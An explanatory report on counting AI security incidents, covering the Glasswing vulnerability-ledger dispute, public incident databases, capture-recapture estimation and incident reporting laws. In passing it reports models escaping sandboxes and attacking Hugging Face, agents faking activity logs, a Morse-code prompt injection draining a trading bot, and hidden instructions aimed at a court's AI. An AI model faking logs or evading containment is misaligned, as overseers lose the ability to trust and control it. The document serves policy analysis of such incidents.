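On 9 November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck assessed these numbers in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The paper counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and finds that attackers had exploited only two of them. It also counts 217 ledger entries marked "fixed", 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in its own table). It contrasts the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure".

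KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, checked the recount against Anthropic's dashboard. The individual numbers matched, but the dashboard showed 629 patched findings, of which only 217 had the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed". One likely explanation is that an entry receives that status only after its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. The choice of numbers makes a large difference:

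| Calculation | Share |
|---|---|
| Marked "fixed", out of all candidates | 0.6% |
| Patched, out of all candidates | 1.7% |
| Marked "fixed", out of findings reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| Patched, out of findings reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 12.4% figure probably understates the eventual total, since more than half of the reported entries entered the ledger after its early September update, and most of those were probably still within a 90-day window. The first row is more relevant to Anthropic's publicity, because a company that advertises thousands of discoveries invites people to ask how many have made software safer.

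The same check contradicts VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled. VulnCheck counted only 15 more "fixed" entries between September and November, but the number of patched findings on the dashboard grew by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In May, 97 findings had been patched out of 1,596 reports, according to Openwall (2026).

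In the press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) misstated the share of entries that maintainers had received. Poireault subtracted the duplicates and withdrawals to get 5,276 entries, then wrote that maintainers had received "almost 13%" of them, or 4,866. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276, and the 13% is a share of all 37,966 candidates. Poireault also described the 5,276 as validated, although many had gone to maintainers without review.

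VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions how useful Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate" is to maintainers. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic gave priority to serious-looking findings, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. The rate also counts real flaws as true positives even if someone had already reported them or the maintainer will probably never fix them. A maintainer who receives an unreviewed report should not assume that it has a 94% chance of being useful.

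The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows why. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. This result does not contradict the 94.2%, because curl is a single, heavily examined project and VulnCheck links the reports to a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. But it shows how much work many weak reports can create.

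Garrity also compared severity ratings using the ledger data that Anthropic chose to publish. By September, maintainers had rated only some of the findings. Among those that Claude had also rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the models, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs a small AI scanner. Readers can still settle much of the dispute with arithmetic, because the stages and most of the definitions are public. They cannot do this for the flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, because those flaws are never publicly recorded.

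AI testing vendors could use the same method without naming their clients. Suppose the invented vendor, which carried out 200 engagements and published about ten, posted a hash of each report on the day it was finished, along with the highest severity it contained. Readers of the published case studies could then see that there were 200 engagements and that 20 had severe findings. The vendor could still leave an engagement off the list, so someone with access to its contracts would have to check that the list was complete.

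## What public incident databases record, and what they miss

An AI security failure usually enters the public record only when a journalist, a court or the affected company discloses it. If a vendor's testers get a bank's chatbot to reveal a customer's balance and their report stays confidential, no public database will mention it. The same is true if a criminal later uses the same trick on a real customer and the bank keeps quiet.

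The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Both rely heavily on press reports. Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database, while language models do most of the selection for the OECD monitor.

### From news report to incident number

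Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database in 2018. In the early days, according to the AI Incident Database, contributors searched Google and read promising links from the first three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a source. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe what happens next:

1. The submitter enters the source's text, author and publication date. This becomes a "report".
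2. An editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the new report to it.
3. If the event is new, the editor checks that it qualifies as an incident.
4. The editor gives it a number, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the user of the system and whoever was harmed.

A source must describe a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. To judge whether the system contributed, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in a similar way without it. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a bank employee might stop a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not count, because the robot's own safeguard prevented the harm.

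These rules exclude most of what AI testers find, even when the testers publish it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out benchmark failures, errors that stay inside a test, and attack demonstrations that harmed nobody. Editors can record such a danger separately as an "issue". The attacks during Irregular's tests were different because they reached real organisations.

Editors do not investigate whether a report is true. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in titles where the facts are uncertain, and they may revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines it. A researcher who counts entries therefore counts public allegations, some much better supported than others.

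### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor turns news articles into entries. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event receives the majority label. Another model writes a summary of the event from three leading articles and checks whether the monitor already includes it.

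The OECD says it does not verify the articles, and its description gives no error rate for the models. Even a low error rate could make a large share of the entries false, because the monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and, by one of the OECD's figures, keeps around ten. If ten events a day qualified and the models wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990, they would add about ten false entries, or half the total.

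The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The models write the summary when they create the entry, so a correction published a week later may not appear in it. ESET took about a week to correct its account of PromptLock, which has an entry in the monitor.

### Why the totals differ

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
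|---|---|---|
| Latest total | Numbered up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 | About 17,629 in mid-September 2026 |
| Recent growth | 148 in three months, or 1.6 a day | About 20 a day since late February |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Incidents | Hazards |
| Dangers without a harmful event | Separate "issues" | Hazards, included in the total |

The incident numbers slightly overstate the first total because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. The OECD's growth rate comes from comparing its September total with the 13,664 it showed in late February. That rate falls between the two daily averages given on the OECD's methodology page, 10 and 30. The lower average may be out of date. According to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, or 11 a day.

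Hazards explain part of the gap between the databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Excluding hazards reduces the OECD total from about ten times the AI Incident Database count to just over six times.

The entries suggest why. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed nine incidents and eight hazards dated 12–14 September 2026. None of the hazards was a near miss. They included a warning from China's security minister, a UN official's call for regulation, a study of overreliance on chatbots, and the launch of Meta's Muse agent. Two appeared to cover the same call by AI executives to slow development.

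Several of the nine incidents would also have been doubtful candidates for the AI Incident Database. In one, researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots. The OECD's models classified this as a violation of rights, whereas Atherton and McGregor would normally class it as an issue. Another incident concerned how Iowa would spend a legal settlement with Meta, and the human editors would probably attach it to an older event. Seventeen entries from three days are too few to estimate the proportion of doubtful ones, but they show that the OECD's total is not a count of separate harmful events.

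*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a third collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". That definition excludes any harm that everyone involved keeps secret.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies break each attack into steps, which makes them more useful to a security team than a short news summary. MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. In one incident, from 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. In one exercise, Microsoft's red team disrupted an internal cloud service. In another, the startup Mithril Security altered an open model to state a falsehood and uploaded it to a public site.

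The case studies include tests as well as real attacks, so their total is not a count of real attacks. The number of tests depends partly on how many demonstrations security companies choose to publish. Reports made through MITRE's confidential sharing scheme do not automatically become public case studies.

### What counts as one incident

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies four recurring difficulties in counting them.

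Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm lasted for years because some children went into foster care. A database editor could record the case as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

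Other failures repeat. A chatbot with millions of users may harm thousands of them in nearly the same way, even if it rarely gives a dangerous answer. The database lets editors record such cases as "variants" of a known incident, but there would be too many to list them all.

Some harms are visible only across a whole population. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election fraud videos to people who already doubted an election's result. It is hard to identify anyone harmed by a particular recommendation, so the editors recorded the effect as a single incident.

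Finally, some facts can never be recovered. A company may have kept no logs, or nobody may be able to establish what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues point out that compulsory reporting would not remove this uncertainty. To account for it, one classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as known or only possible.

Because of these choices, entries vary widely in scale. Those added between May and July 2026 include separate entries for two scams in which someone used a fake picture of a missing dog to get money from its owners, and a single entry for Discord's reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users.

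### How the press shapes the record

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news coverage favours incidents that are new, emotive or deadly over technical ones. Coverage may therefore miss serious AI security failures, such as an agent reading a file it should not have opened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence seldom produce an event that anyone reports.

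Language also has a large effect on what the databases record. The same paper notes that all three repositories rely mainly on English-language sources. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching Kosovo's local press and working backwards after reports of manipulated media around the country's election. Judging by the roundup's titles and groupings, 14 of the 25 political entries added in those three months concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of frequency. They show how much an editor can find by looking closely at one country, and suggest that similar searches elsewhere would turn up many more cases.

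Delays in adding incidents distort recent trends. One entry added in the same period concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition, while several events involving AI agents in late July missed the roundup's cutoff. A chart of incidents by date will therefore tend to undercount the latest months until editors catch up. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of reporting lag, but it measures only the time from an event to its first news report, not the further wait for an editor to create an entry.

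### Changing attention and missing denominators

According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny partly explains the overall rise.

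Attention can also push the count down, because journalists may stop covering a kind of failure once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses incident data to study insurance, describes both effects and treats underreporting as probably much the larger. This is a judgement, because measuring either effect would require knowing how many incidents go unreported. If it is right, a falling count would be poor evidence of safer AI.

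The OECD tries to adjust for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI-related news events. In an abstract for a January 2026 talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share stayed stable, but on its monitor's website, it describes the share as having fallen. The share doesn't account for how much AI is used, and it would fall if newspapers doubled their coverage of product launches, even if AI became no safer.

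The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have a rising share of coverage, some a falling share, and some intermittent bursts. These patterns are useful for studying public debate, but a falling share is ambiguous as evidence about harm because the number of reports may still be growing. If reports about one theme rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, its share would halve, from 10% to 5%, while the number of reports grew by half.

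Comparing companies also requires a denominator, such as the number of users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which was outside its sample of registered companies, was linked to more incidents than any of them except Alphabet, but OpenAI also has a very large number of users. If one company has 200 incidents and a billion users, and another has 20 incidents and ten million users, the second has a tenth of the incidents but ten times as many per user. Even per-user rates are comparable only if journalists notice the same proportion of each company's failures, and they probably pay more attention to famous companies. Booth also reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, so many incidents cannot be counted against any company.

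The editors are not entirely consistent about what the data can support. In June, McGregor (2026) called the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor and Atherton were more careful in their October guide, warning researchers not to treat the database as a census or use its counts as comparative safety rates without a sound denominator.

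### Why companies and governments have not filled the gaps

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. Eight years later, they largely haven't, and McGregor blames liability more than indifference. Engineers need a detailed account of how a product hurt someone to prevent a repeat, but a victim's lawyer would want the same account. The legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other cases waiting on the result.

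Many companies record complaints and bugs, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the word "harm". McGregor proposes that company lawyers turn incident records into engineering requirements. This could make products safer, but it would give outsiders no new evidence.

Governments already coordinate information about security flaws, and companies generally accept this. Collecting evidence that could increase powerful companies' liability is politically harder. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. If they follow this advice, official data on attacks may improve sooner than data on discrimination or psychological harm.

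### Estimating the missing cases

Booth reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, is working with the database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists also have to study unreported cases. One of their established techniques, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many are missing.

Let N be the true number of incidents. One list contains n1 of them, another contains n2, and m incidents appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m/n2) should be about the same as the share of all incidents on the first (n1/N). Setting these equal gives:

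N = n1·n2/m

Suppose the press covers 200 of the 1,000 AI incidents in a hypothetical year. Two databases search the news independently, and each finds half of the covered incidents, so n1 and n2 are both 100. A covered incident has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of appearing in both, so the expected overlap is 50. The estimated total is therefore 100 × 100/50 = 200, which is the number of incidents the press covered rather than the 1,000 that occurred.

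That is the number of incidents the press covered, not the true total of 1,000. The other 800 could not appear on either list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate them. An incident on one list must have had press coverage, which makes it much more likely to be on the other list too. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, and because the estimate is divided by the overlap, m, it is too low.

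The result holds even if the databases find some of the uncovered incidents. If each database also finds 2.5% of them, perhaps through direct submissions, each list has 120 incidents, the expected overlap is 50.5, and the estimate rises only to about 285.

More generally, let p1 and p2 be an incident's chances of appearing on each list. With large lists, the method gives approximately:

estimate = N / (1 + C/(a1·a2))

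Here a1 and a2 are the averages of p1 and p2, and C is the covariance of p1 and p2, which is positive when incidents that are more likely to be recorded in one database are also more likely to be recorded in the other. In the original example, a1 and a2 are both 0.1 and C is 0.04, so the estimate is N/5.

Other errors push the estimate up. If researchers fail to match 10 of the 50 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 250. Databases that specialise in different languages would also share fewer incidents than the formula assumes. Applying the formula to the real collections would be especially risky because the OECD monitor can split one event into several entries, and one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover thousands of victims.

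A list compiled without press reports would help much more than a third news database. Suppose an insurer had a random sample of 50 from the 1,000 incidents. About five would also be among the 100 in a news database, and the formula would give 100 × 50/5 = 1,000. With so few matches, the estimate depends heavily on chance. Three matches would give about 1,667 and eight would give 625. Real insurance claims would not be a random sample either, because costly incidents are more likely to lead to both claims and news coverage. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to its monitor, which could supply partly independent lists if it records where each case came from.

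### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are most useful to someone who needs examples. Nineteen of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup concern errors in formal records such as court filings and policy papers, and many involve invented citations or quotations. A law firm can see from these that it should check every citation, even without knowing how common such errors are. A bank commissioning an assessment could search the databases for attacks on customer service chatbots and ask the vendor to try them. It would find one from May 2026, in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly helped attackers take over prominent Instagram accounts.

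The databases can also be used to check claims that something has never happened outside a test. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. The same month, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI system. One well-supported entry can refute a claim that nobody has tried prompt injection on a real institution. The reader still has to open the attached reports, because an entry only summarises what they allege.

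Incident databases can list a security vendor's own work as a cause of harm. In one entry from the roundup, an AI-assisted threat report by the security company Koi Security allegedly led to the blocking of another business's web domains. An error in a threat report can therefore hurt a company that never hired the vendor.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for common harms such as deepfake scams, where unreported cases must far outnumber duplicates. It is a less safe assumption for rare harms. If a database lists three AI-run ransomware attacks, but one is a laboratory prototype and another is a duplicate, it contains only one real attack.

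## Confidential sharing and compulsory reporting of AI incidents

The lab, the vendor or the client whose chatbot failed usually knows about an incident even when public databases miss it. Governments can try to make it safer for these companies to share what they know in private, or require them to report it. By late 2026, the United States had several voluntary schemes, some not yet operating, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed reporting laws.

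### Why companies keep incident data

Legal risk is one reason companies are reluctant to share AI incidents. McGregor pointed out that an account of a failure can help a victim's lawyer. Competitors who exchange sensitive information may also break antitrust law.

A testing vendor also seldom has the right to share what it finds. If its testers discover a way to read other customers' balances at one bank, the contract with that bank normally forbids them to warn other banks. Irregular gave a similar reason for disclosing so little in 2026.

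Companies that disclose incidents can also look worse than those that don't. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED warned against assuming that the others had nothing to disclose, and Meta and Google later confirmed cases of their own.

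Most of the benefit of sharing also goes to others. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of ten banks with similar chatbots is attacked and repairs the flaw. Warning the other nine would save them an average of $200,000 each, or $1.8 million in total, but would cost the first bank $300,000 in legal work and added risk. The first bank gains nothing from the warning, so it stays quiet, even though the savings would be six times the cost.

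If every bank had one such attack a year and they all shared, sharing would cost each bank $300,000 and bring it nine warnings worth $1.8 million in total. But a bank would gain even more by receiving warnings and sending none. Legal protection lowers the $300,000 cost but gives banks no reason to pay the rest. A sharing scheme can give them one by admitting only companies that contribute, and a government can do so by fining companies that don't.

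### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American attempt to reduce the legal risk. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Act does not override private contracts, so a vendor that has promised a bank confidentiality is still bound by that promise.

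The law expired at the end of September 2025, after ten years. Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with gaps between some of them. A stopgap funding bill extended it from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups have asked for a long-term renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is holding out for an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The December deadline was still in place in mid-November.

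The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that had yet to start sharing. This is one person's impression, and it comes from a group with long-established habits of sharing, whereas AI companies are more like the organisations that had yet to start.

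Daniel also thinks the Act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies would need to share. He would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

### Voluntary schemes in the United States

| Scheme | Who reports what | Who sees it | What the public gets | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
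| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone; incidents involving AI systems | A vetted group, without identifying details | Nothing automatically | Launched October 2024 |
| CISA's playbook | AI developers, suppliers and users; incidents and flaws | CISA and the partners it chooses | Alerts, if CISA issues them | Published January 2025 |
| AI information-sharing centre | AI companies; threats, flaws and incidents | Members and government | Possibly alerts | Planned since July 2025 |
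| ANCHOR-CI | Infrastructure operators and officials; cyber and physical threats | Participants | No promised output | Set up in 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Outside finders; software flaws found with AI | Treasury, partner agencies and software maintainers | Patches | Launched July 2026 |

MITRE's scheme is most like the club of banks, because those who submit incidents are considered for membership of the group that receives the data. That gives companies a reason to contribute, but it also means most outsiders cannot see how many incidents the group has received.

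CISA's playbook for voluntary reporting explains what a company should report after an AI incident and how CISA may share the information. Some of the confidentiality protections depend on the 2015 Act, so they weaken whenever the Act lapses. CISA's own position has also weakened. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts to staff and funding. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has had no visible role in the new task force.

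President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the AI information-sharing centre in July 2025. Similar centres already serve sectors such as banking and healthcare, but this would be the first for a technology. In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials were still weighing options and did not want to duplicate private schemes, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. There has been no sign of a launch since.

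ANCHOR-CI restores regular meetings between officials and companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It replaces a council that the Department of Homeland Security dismantled 15 months earlier. The old council gave participants liability protection, which let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, a sharing group for hospitals and other health organisations, argues that companies won't talk candidly until the government fixes this.

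Gold Eagle is the busiest of the newer schemes, but it covers ordinary software flaws that people find with AI, like those in Anthropic's ledger. The Treasury runs it to collect and prioritise these flaws, and it was already receiving reports at launch, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A vendor that used an AI model to find a flaw in a bank's encryption library could report it there, but a prompt injection against the bank's chatbot might not qualify.

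On 12 November, sixteen months after the Action Plan, the White House task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to voluntarily report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

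- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill adds further conditions and excludes a fall in a company's share price from the damage.

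The text of California's SB 53, published by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it and allows the report to be amended later. It also requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also submit regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 bans materially false statements about such risks, which makes a published safety claim slightly more credible than ordinary marketing.

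The law's first big test was the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The public therefore learned about it from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's voluntary account.

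Both KQED and Mission Local explain the decision partly by saying that SB 53 excludes evaluations, but the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer. The state may have had good grounds for deciding that this did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but that would be a judgement about the facts, and outsiders would need the state's reasoning to assess it.

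The law's preamble helps explain the gap. Its finding on incident reporting, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), is about monitoring AI's effects after deployment, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether no incidents qualified or companies failed to report them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later policy, and concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the emergency office and another has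 joined Anthropic, both of which have a direct interest.

In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November ways to widen incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### Europe, New York and Senator Warner's bill

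The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 has no counterpart to the last category. For example, a hiring system that illegally rejected women could trigger a report in Europe even if it injured no one.

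Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A separate reporting duty covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, by up to 16 months for most systems.

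New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has a much shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

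| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No guaranteed publication |
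| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure | National regulator | No guaranteed publication |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | State government | Yearly report from a new state office |

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would take a different approach at the federal level, keeping incident reporting voluntary and applying its strictest rules to access before release. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a frontier model at least 21 days before launch, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations.

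Under the bill, companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could send confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST would give each incident a single number, identify its causes and publish an anonymised entry in a public database. The original reports would be exempt from disclosure, and sending one would not waive a company's trade secret protection or legal privilege. But the database provisions give no immunity from lawsuits, so they only partly address the lawyers' worry.

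The bill defines an incident very broadly, including any event that "materially increases" the ability to manipulate an AI system in order to subvert it. A vendor's discovery of a new jailbreak might qualify even if nobody had used it. The database could then collect near misses and flaws that SB 53 doesn't cover, but its total would count harmful events together with test results unless NIST labelled the entries clearly. The bill calls for non-binding NIST guidance on what "materially increases" means.

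### Whether paid testers must report

None of these laws requires a testing vendor to report an incident that it causes or discovers. SB 53 places that duty on the developer, New York's law on large developers, and the AI Act on the developer or provider. A vendor's staff could submit a confidential report through the public portal run by Cal OES, California's emergency office. But Cal OES must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review any others, and the vendor's contract might forbid its staff from submitting a report.

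This also leaves a gap in timing, because the 15 days in SB 53 begin when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI about attacks by OpenAI's models during Irregular's tests. If the attacks had met the threshold and Irregular had not reported them to OpenAI, OpenAI's deadline would not have started until it found out some other way. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring testers to tell the developer promptly, and clients could put the same duty in their contracts.

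From 2029, according to Moses, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts AI audits to register and meet standards for independence and reporting. The law's effect on security vendors will depend on which of their tests count as audits.

### Lessons from nine other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed systems, so their sample probably includes few failed ones. They also excluded attacks on AI systems and considered only harm to people's safety or rights. Their findings therefore apply more directly to an agent that damages someone's data than to a new jailbreak, which an attacker could copy from a report.

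Research has found that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from its failures or to hold companies responsible, but seldom does both well. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer an embarrassing incident. Regulators usually run compulsory systems, while agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the ones meant for learning. Regulators may also have a motive to avoid collecting reports, because a long list of accidents can make the regulator look bad.

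The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that did not appear in other sources.

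American railways copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, again with NASA running it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective, so confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough to make the scheme succeed. Wei and Heim credit much of aviation's success to the industry's early involvement. They doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily, because they compete fiercely and have shared little about their models and training data. AI also lacks the trade unions that help run some of aviation's other schemes.

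Compulsory reporting has some measurable benefits. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Breach-related complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. SB 53's deception clause gives companies similar room to decide that they have nothing to report, because it exempts certain tests and requires "materially increased" risk.

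A high threshold for compulsory reporting excludes most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that covered only major harm would miss more than 99% of them. Wei and Heim therefore recommend combining compulsory reports of severe harm with voluntary, non-punitive reports of near misses.

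### Candour and public checking

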